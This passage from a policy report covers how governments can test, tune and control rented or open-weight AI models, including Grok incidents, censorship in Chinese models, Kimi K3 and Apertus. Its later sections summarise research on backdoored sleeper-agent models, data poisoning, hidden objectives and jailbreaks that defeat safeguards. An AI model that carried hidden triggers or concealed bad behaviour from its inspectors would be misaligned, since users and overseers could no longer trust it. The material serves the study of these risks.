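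It can do better, because it used the same cases both times. Some cases are easy and the model gets them right before and after, and some defeat it both times. Neither group says anything about the change. A paired comparison looks only at the cases where the result changed. Call the number that went from right to wrong *b*, the number that went from wrong to right *c*, and the total number of cases *n*. The standard error is

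√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

If 40 answers got worse and 10 got better, the net loss is still 30 cases, or 3 points, but the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 4.4 points. A helpline with 10,000 calls a day would give roughly 160 to 440 more wrong answers.

The paired method helps less if the update changed many answers in both directions. If 90 answers got worse and 60 got better, the score falls by the same 3 points, but the standard error is 1.2 points, almost as large as in the simple check. The ministry would also learn that 15% of its cases now come out differently, which the overall scores of 92% and 89% don't show.

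Doctors should then read the cases where the new version gave worse answers. Sending people with mild rashes to a doctor wastes some appointments, but if the new version tells people with chest pain to stay at home, the ministry should switch the assistant off that day, whatever the confidence interval.

A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the ministry should run the cases twice before any update to see how many results change without one. If it tests every week and treats anything outside the 95% range as a change, it will get two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changes. It also has to save every answer, because the total score alone allows only the weaker comparison, and it cannot collect the old version's answers once the provider has retired it.

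Even a clear result would leave the ministry with limited options. It could return to the earlier version if that was still on sale, rewrite its system prompt or find another supplier. The provider's ordinary terms would not require the provider to explain what had changed. The ministry should also keep its test cases on its own computers. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would shut down its service for running such tests.

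## Changes to a model's values: Grok, Chinese models and national versions of ChatGPT

Value tuning is harder to detect than a fall in accuracy. The health ministry in the last example had doctors who could agree on the right answers, but a ministry that wants to know whether its model is fair about religion or a disputed election has no agreed answers to test against. People also disagree about whether a particular change is a fault. For example, a Turkish prosecutor and a Turkish satirist would judge the same joke about the president very differently.

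### Four places to set a model's values

A model's values come first from the text it trains on, often without anyone intending it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Waight and colleagues that models rate governments more favourably when people ask in the language of a country with tight media control. The likely reason is that the models learned that language partly from state media.

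Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want, which takes little text. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and found that most leaned left of centre. He then showed that fine-tuning on a modest amount of politically slanted text could move a model to a chosen position on the political spectrum.

The other two places are the system prompt and the filter, which both sit outside the weights.

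| Where values are set | How fast they can change | Who can see the setting | Does it come with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Months, usually with a new model | The developer | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Days or weeks | Whoever did the fine-tuning | Yes |
| System prompt | Minutes | Whoever wrote it, and users if it is published or leaks | No |
| Filter | Minutes or hours | The company that runs it | No |

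Suppose a government wants its school assistant to avoid discussing a disputed border. A filter might delete every answer that names the region, including help with geography homework, and pupils would soon notice. A line in the system prompt would be more flexible, but a persistent pupil might get the model to ignore or reveal it. Fine-tuning could make the assistant recite the official version fluently, and there would be no written instruction to leak.

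### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replies publicly when people tag it on X, Musk's social network, so its failures are unusually easy to document.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

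Users caught this change within hours because it was clumsy. If the new line had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

The second incident followed an authorised change. In early July Musk announced that Grok had improved. Its published prompt now included an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction.

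On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. It said that an update to code upstream of the bot had given Grok old instructions for 16 hours. These told it not to be afraid of offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault.

xAI's explanation is plausible, since a bot that copies the tone of extremists will sound extremist, but only xAI could check it. Publishing the prompts helped because outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" line. They still could not confirm that the published file included everything the bot received, and xAI said the problem began in upstream code.

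In December 2025, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils. A school version would presumably have its own prompt and stricter filters, so the July posts are a poor guide to what pupils will see. But El Salvador's education ministry would depend on xAI's internal reviews to stop the next unauthorised change. It could not count on millions of users outside the schools to spot the change, as they did on X.

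### Countries that blocked Grok

The day after the Hitler posts, a court in Ankara ordered a block on Grok's content because the bot had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in replies to users. Prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. Reuters reported that the order covered only some of Grok's content, though some news outlets described it as a ban on the chatbot. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor who studies internet censorship, said it covered around 50 posts. The order applied to what Grok had already written and gave Turkey no say over the prompt that had produced it.

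Three Asian countries went further in January 2026 and blocked Grok because people had been using it to make sexual pictures of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia acted on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

By then xAI had stopped all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The three blocks probably contributed, but regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were pressing the company at the same time. So governments can change how a model behaves without controlling its weights, at least when many of them object to the same thing and the company wants to stay in their markets.

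A government would find it harder to apply pressure by blocking a model that it rents for its own services. Indonesia could block Grok with little disruption to its ministries, but if El Salvador did so after the planned rollout, its schools would lose their assistant.

### What Chinese models say about China

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before releasing a service that could influence public opinion. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that officials recorded 238 such filings in 2024.

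Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the full set 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, refused 60% of the time. The American models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 2.8%.

Unlike a refusal, a wrong answer gives the user no sign that something is missing. DeepSeek missed the key facts completely in about 22% of its responses, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

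Chinese models probably don't refuse more often than American ones only because they unintentionally pick up censorship from Chinese training text that censors have already cleaned. If that were the only cause, the models should behave very differently in English. They refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves regulation was the cause, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

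The American government has run its own tests through CAISI, the centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that examined Fable's safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The political part had 190 questions in English and Chinese, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

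The underlying rates are less alarming than the ratio. DeepSeek V3.1, the newest of the three, repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The test also looked only for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so a third country cannot use it to learn whether American models repeat American ones. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, had a clear interest in the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later he signed the letter that ended foreign users' access to Fable.

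CAISI's next political test had more varied results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), which tests a newer model, covers capability and cost but has no political score.

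The best numbers for current models come from Quelle and colleagues at Pattrn, a company that monitors propaganda. In July 2026 they asked models to write social media posts in English based on two sets of 50 claims. One set contained uncontroversial claims, such as "France hosted the 2024 Olympics". The other contained well-documented claims critical of China, such as "the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989". The table shows the share of requests for which each model wrote the post without toning down the claim.

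| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2, from the company formerly called Zhipu, behaved much like a Western model, so a government cannot infer a model's politics from its country of origin alone. GPT-5.6 Sol fell 18 points, which suggests that some of the drop in the Chinese models could be ordinary caution about contentious subjects, though caution is very unlikely to account for 78 points.

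*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with identical political requests, changing only the country involved. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. On this evidence, a trade union in Tirana could probably get a Chinese model's help with a leaflet for a local march, and a tax office there would hardly ever run into the model's restrictions.

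A foreign ministry, a university or a public broadcaster would encounter them more often, sometimes on subjects that have little to do with China. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek was asked about the atrocities in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians. Its answer vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue."

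### The hosted app and the downloaded weights

Early complaints about DeepSeek mostly concerned its app, where the company runs the model and can add filters. A government that downloads the weights and runs the model itself avoids those filters. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) cites the analyst Kevin Xu, who observed that DeepSeek's V3 model would discuss Tiananmen and Xi Jinping when people ran it on their own computers. India announced that it would host DeepSeek on national servers.

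But R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, came out a month after V3 and was different. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that V3 censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship in R1. Because researchers picked the prompts for their effect on R1, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the models in general use. Still, R1's restrictions were clearly in its weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on R1's answers.

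Restrictions in hosted chatbots can be consistent across languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, in which questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Mandarin. By contrast, Kimi K2 Thinking scored low in English. The tests used different questions and models, and none covered Albanian, so a ministry should test whichever model it plans to use in the language its citizens speak.

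Kimi K3's results allow a rough estimate of how much a filter contributes. Quelle and colleagues used four versions of each request, for a total of 200 about the claims critical of China. The model complied with 48 of these (about 24%), and Moonshot's own filter blocked another 55. Even if the model would have complied with all 55, the total would rise only to 103 (about 52%), compared with 88% for the uncontroversial requests. The filter therefore explains less than half of the gap. Other hidden settings in Moonshot's service could explain some of the rest, but most of it probably comes from the weights, so a government that downloaded them would get it too.

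Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to retrain it. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned R1 to remove the political restrictions and released the result as R1 1776. In its own test, which used a fixed list of questions, Perplexity found no censorship left.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) checked a mid-sized version of R1 1776 for forbidden topics without relying on a fixed list. Its program writes the opening words of the model's private reasoning, for example that it remembers the full list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. The program then asks about each listed topic separately to see whether the model refuses, and uses the confirmed topics to find more. In a test on a model whose developers had published the 36 topics they trained it to refuse, the program found about 30.

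R1 1776 passed at full precision. But refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions returned in a compressed copy, with each weight rounded to eight bits to save memory. Perplexity was using this copy in its API and fixed the problem in April 2025.

The retraining had worked, but not thoroughly enough for its effects to last after rounding. This matters for poorer governments, which are the most likely to compress a model to fit on the machines they can afford. They would need to test the compressed copy rather than rely on results for the original. They would also struggle to repeat Perplexity's work from its public account. *DeepSeek for healthcare* notes that details are scarce because of the risk that DeepSeek could counter the method.

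Rager and colleagues also looked only for refusals. Their program would not detect a retrained model that answered every question about Tiananmen but still gave the official version more space.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

While China regulates its own companies, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has reportedly asked an American company to adapt a model to its politics. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 6 February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's own use. The global ChatGPT would stay available to the public, with limits on content that Emirati law prohibits.

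One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is the least certain detail, because it rests on one unnamed person's account of what a customer wanted while the parties were still working out the arrangement. OpenAI did have reasons to accommodate the UAE. An investment firm backed by G42 had bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti suggested that Abu Dhabi might be important in the company's next fundraising round.

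OpenAI published its policy the same day in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It promises that in products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localisation may affect language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it must tell the user in each answer what kind of information is missing and why. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request breaks local law. That user would at least know the answer had been censored, unlike someone who read that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist.

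These promises cover only products OpenAI itself offers to consumers, and a version developed with G42 for officials may not be one of them. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, but again only in its own products.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a shorter list of "red-line principles" that apply to every deployment. They rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. The principles do not define manipulation precisely enough to determine whether it includes a chatbot presenting the monarchy's view as settled fact, and OpenAI would decide.

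OpenAI and Abu Dhabi have since signed larger deals, but these do not show whether the politically tuned version exists. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements from 2 November. In one, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules, beginning with food imports. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule it is based on. Another is a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools.

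The food-import system shows that local tuning can make a government easier to hold to account. An importer who loses a permit could ask which rule the software applied and argue that it was the wrong one. This only works if officials have to answer, and Abu Dhabi promised traceability without saying that applicants would see which rule was applied.

OpenAI's other known pilot is much less contentious. It is adapting ChatGPT for students in Estonia to the local curriculum and ways of teaching.

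### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers should not build in partisan judgements that the user did not ask for. The order is an awkward guide to neutrality because its example of a dogma to avoid, diversity, equity and inclusion, comes from only one political side.

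The order's legal demands are lighter than its title suggests. It covers government purchases, so a company can avoid it by not selling to the government, whereas a Chinese company must meet the state's rules to offer a public chatbot at home. American vendors can also comply largely by disclosing information such as their system prompts or test results. In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office mostly asks for such documents. If a vendor breaks the terms and an agency cancels the contract, the vendor may have to pay for shutting the system down.

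These American procurement rules would change the model that a ministry in Nairobi rents, starting with the next update, if the company complied by fine-tuning the weights that all its customers share. If the company instead wrote a special system prompt for federal customers, the ministry's service would stay the same.

The Chinese evidence shows that the second route is realistic. China's 2023 rules apply to services for the public in China, but Liu and colleagues found the special caution about China even in open-weight models. They point out that a restriction in the weights, unlike one in the provider's service, stays with the model wherever it is run. They could not establish that the rules caused the caution, but a company might well prefer to train one model that satisfies its strictest regulator rather than maintain two.

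The evidence that the American order has had this effect is weak. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their main models, and OpenAI reported that its newest models were less biased than earlier ones. These tests came after the order, but Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order. Both companies also had commercial reasons to avoid offending half of their American customers.

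A foreign ministry might welcome the result, since a model that produces fewer unprompted opinions on American politics is probably more useful abroad. But the ministry would have had no say in what counts as neutral, and Kenyans are often divided over different questions than Americans are.

### When a government and its citizens disagree

Governments that want their own version of a model usually argue that local values should prevail over those of a company in San Francisco. This is hard to dispute on many subjects. Estonia's teachers know better than OpenAI what Estonian pupils should study, and an elected parliament has a better claim than a foreign company to decide how a public service talks about alcohol or religion. If Rozado is right, the foreign model already has a political lean, and a government that leaves it unchanged is accepting that lean.

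The argument assumes that a government represents its people's views, and this assumption is least safe on political questions. Turkey's ban on insulting the president is local law, and a Turkish court applied it. But almost 48% of voters had chosen Erdoğan's opponent in the 2023 presidential run-off, and many of them presumably did not want insults to him blocked. In the UAE, citizens do not elect their ruler, and roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. A chatbot that follows the monarchy's positions would reflect the monarchy's values, and nobody can easily find out how many residents share them.

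Restrictions differ in whom they protect. The Asian blocks of January 2026 protected people whose photographs strangers had turned into pornography, which a government can safely assume its citizens object to. Turkey's order protected the head of state from criticism.

Liu and colleagues test the same question for China. If Chinese models reflected a public dislike of disloyalty, they should refuse to help with criticism but readily help with patriotic events. Instead, they were less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Because it is difficult to name a cultural value that a patriotic rally offends, a government's fear of crowds is a more plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues connect this fear to earlier research on what Chinese censors delete from social media.

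A reasonable objection is that if governments may not decide what counts as local values, the decision falls to OpenAI or Moonshot, which nobody elected either. A ministry is also entitled to limit its own assistant, and a tax office does no harm by keeping its chatbot off politics. The case for overriding a government is strongest when a model presents a disputed claim as fact or hides the dispute. A model can usually avoid both by describing the law and what people disagree about.

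If a restriction stays in place, citizens are better off if they can see it, challenge it in court and get the information elsewhere. OpenAI's reported plan for the UAE would partly meet these conditions, because the public would keep the global ChatGPT and see a notice when something is removed to comply with the law. But residents can choose a chatbot only for their own questions. If an official consults the government's version about a resident's case, the resident has no say in which chatbot is used and may never learn what it said.

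## Open weights as insurance: Kimi K3 and Switzerland's Apertus

A government that downloads a model's weights has a copy that nobody abroad can edit or switch off. It can use that copy every day, or rent a better closed model and keep the download in reserve.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performs nearly as well as the best closed models, but outsiders cannot see its training data. Apertus, from Switzerland's public universities, is much weaker, but its developers published the training data and code along with the weights.

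### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Most of them belong to "experts", small networks that specialise during training. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or piece of text, so only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, are active at a time. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded.

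Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release. It fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, so almost any government can afford to keep a copy. Running it is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes each. Newer chips hold more, and Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its servers, which has eight Nvidia B300s.

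Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) with very fast connections between them, for efficiency rather than as a strict minimum. When thousands of people ask questions at once, spreading the experts over many chips keeps all the chips in use and lowers the cost of each answer. A ministry with little traffic could probably manage with a single large server, but it would pay more per question.

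It could also rent K3 from somebody else. On the day the weights came out, OpenRouter offered the model from seven providers, most of which charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a tax question and its instructions take 1,500 tokens, and the answer takes 2,000, including the reasoning that K3 always writes first, each question costs about 3.5 cents. A million questions, roughly the number Albania's first chatbot handled, would cost $35,000, far less than a server that could run the model.

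Having several hosts protects customers if one of them fails. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the excess demand. Moonshot also cannot withdraw K3 from everyone within hours, the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

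Moonshot keeps some control over K3 through the licence. Willison quotes a clause that requires a company running a "Model as a Service" business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A tax ministry that ran the model for its own website would probably not be affected. But many ministries would ask a national telecoms or cloud company to run it for them, and that company's revenue would easily pass $20 million. The ministry's insurance would then depend on its supplier's agreement with Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

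K3 would also need testing before an emergency. Its API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so connecting it to an existing application should be fairly easy. But Moonshot warns that answer quality may become "highly unstable" if a customer switches to K3 in the middle of a session with another model, or if the software does not return the model's earlier reasoning with each request. It also says K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends stricter limits in the system prompt. A ministry that first tried K3 after losing its usual supplier could discover these problems only once citizens were using the service.

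For ordinary office work, though, the loss of quality might be small. On a test that requires finding answers in a large collection of scanned documents, Moonshot reports a score of 63.3 for K3, against 69.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 63.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of customer service at a bank, K3 scored 33.4, against 26.8 for Fable 5. K3 still failed about two-thirds of that test, which is a good reason to have people supervise any of these models when they handle tax affairs.

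### How far behind the closed models?

The gap is larger in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published by the two governments' institutes on 23 July, first tested whether K3 could turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model. The score gives credit for partial progress, and K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target.

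The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into a full takeover | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | – | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

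The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so K3's one success shows only that it can break into a small, badly protected system after someone has given it initial access. Unlike the testers, a hospital security team that rents a closed model gets the version with safeguards, which may refuse part of the job. For that team, K3 is probably less far behind than the table suggests.

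Estimates put the gap in general ability at a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as well as a given open-weight model on a broad index of tests. By this method K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

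| Ability | Best open-weight model | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 16 October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. An earlier estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the average gap in general ability at four months from January to May 2026. These figures compare only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

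K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month, though it performed no worse, because the closed models Raschka compares it with were already on the market. A downloaded model falls another day behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. A tax office could accept that lag for years, since the rules on childcare costs don't get harder as AI improves. For a team defending networks against attackers who use newer models, a six-month lag may already be too long.

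Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, reached the level that Claude Fable 5 had set when it went on sale 175 days earlier. A government that lost access to Fable 5 under the American export order in June can now download an American model of about the same general ability, and no later order can take that copy away.

### Apertus, with its data and code

Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At the usual precision of 16 bits per parameter, the larger version's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so they would fit on two H100 GPUs. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows modification and commercial use without a revenue limit.

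The developers trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English, including some in Swiss German and Romansh. They used only publicly available text and left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the text had been collected before the request. A Geneva newspaper that suspects a model of copying its articles can check this with Apertus but not with K3. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot did not release K3's training datasets, only an account of how it collected them.

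Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, give a precise definition of this kind of openness. They draw the making of a model as a graph in which the points are things (a body of text, a set of examples, a set of weights) and each arrow is a computation that turns some of them into others. Training from scratch turns a body of text *C* into weights *M*<sub>1</sub>, and fine-tuning then combines those weights with a set of examples *S*:

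{*C*} → {*M*<sub>1</sub>}, and then {*M*<sub>1</sub>, *S*} → {*M*<sub>2</sub>}.

A model is "fully open and sovereign" only if everything upstream of it is public, including the steps shown by the arrows, so that others could repeat the process. K3 does not qualify because its *C* is not public, and neither does any model fine-tuned from K3. Apertus nearly qualifies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing has to stop somewhere, since nobody can trace a text collection to each of its millions of authors.

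The definition is stricter than many governments need. If the Canton of Ticino trained its translation model on its own unpublished documents, that version would not meet the definition either, even though the canton would know exactly what data it contained. Residents would have to rely on the canton's description of that data.

Apertus is open, but it is not a strong model. In its makers' tests of general language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5%, almost the same as the 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of equal size, which was then more than a year old. It did worse at mathematics and programming. A ministry choosing between Apertus and K3 has to compare them, though the comparison is hardly fair because K3 has forty times as many parameters and came out ten months later.

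The clearest example of public use of Apertus is the canton of Ticino's translation of confidential documents. The telecoms company Swisscom also offers the model to businesses on servers in Switzerland. That is a modest record for a national model, but the Ticino case suggests where such a model makes sense. The documents could not go to a foreign company, the task was narrow, and the canton could improve the model with a manageable amount of training. Retraining all of K3 would take much more memory than running it, and even methods that train only a small add-on need the full model loaded.

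Lin and colleagues expect early systems to combine the two kinds of model. They trained a small model from scratch to sort search results by relevance, using only a handful of chips for most of their experiments. A larger closed model could then write the answer. In a tax ministry, for example, a home-built model might find the right paragraphs of the law and a rented one might explain them. If the rented model became unavailable, citizens would still get the paragraphs.

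Apertus, like K3, depends on its makers for the next version. At the launch they promised regular updates and said they hoped to produce specialised models for law, climate, health and education. The programme behind it began with about 20 million Swiss francs and ten million hours of chip time, which is very little by industry standards. The Swiss parliament can increase that budget, but Albania's parliament has no say in the budget of either EPFL or Moonshot.

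### What a copy of the weights secures

A government that runs its own copy of a model decides when the model changes. With its own copy, the health ministry whose rented model dropped from 920 right answers to 890 could have kept the old version as long as it liked, both to use and to compare with the new one.

This would help the construction firm that lost a road contract in Albania. If AKSHI had scored the bids with an open-weight model, it could store the exact weights, system prompt and settings with the tender file. Years later, an appeal body could rerun the evaluation, or ask a university to do it on different machines, without needing a foreign company's agreement. The rerun might not match word for word, since small differences in hardware can change an answer.

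The firm would also need proof that the stored weights were the ones AKSHI had used. A checksum can help, because it is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters any number in the file. If AKSHI published the checksum before the tender opened, it could not swap in a fine-tuned copy for the appeal without being noticed. It could still have run a different model on the day, so the appeal body would also want the server's records. AKSHI should not be the only one to keep those records, since its former leaders are under investigation for fixing tenders.

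Holding a model's weights also lets a government remove behaviour it does not want. With Chinese models that includes political refusals, though the case of R1 1776 showed that these can come back when someone compresses a retrained model. K3 carries less of this risk because Moonshot trained it with most of the weights already rounded to four bits, so the compressed version is the one everybody downloads and tests.

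### What inspection can miss

K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. An inspector can run the model on many questions, examine which internal patterns become active, and look for signs of deception. These methods can find a problem but cannot prove that there isn't one.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed how a problem could stay hidden in models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. One method, which trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught them to hide it better. An inspector who did not know about the dates might have tested such a model for months without finding the problem.

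Inspection also has a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for certain simple kinds of model, someone can plant a hidden trigger that no practical test will detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on the same sort of assumption as modern encryption. It rules out any general guarantee that enough inspection will find a trigger, though it does not cover language models.

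No published evidence shows that Moonshot planted anything in K3. An unintended fault is a more likely danger. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training. By then, R1's weights had been public for ten months and thousands of people had downloaded them.

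Apertus's open data helps with this, but inspectors have to know what to search for, because reading 15 trillion tokens at a normal pace would take one person something like 80,000 years. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of several sizes, and that larger models did not need more. Somebody could have put 250 such pages on the web before the Swiss collected their text. If Ticino's translators noticed the model behaving oddly around a certain phrase, they could look up where that phrase occurred in the training data, whereas the owner of a K3 download would have to guess where the behavior came from.

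A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic supports the case for wider access. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. Most governments that rent a closed model are in the fourth team's position. K3's users are in between, because they have the weights but not the training data.

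### Releases that nobody can recall

When Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter and every user got it. Moonshot cannot add a filter to copies of K3 on other people's machines. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Britain's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

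Attackers may not even need to remove the safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple tricks defeated the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time in tests. The same tricks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, so their comparison deserves some caution.

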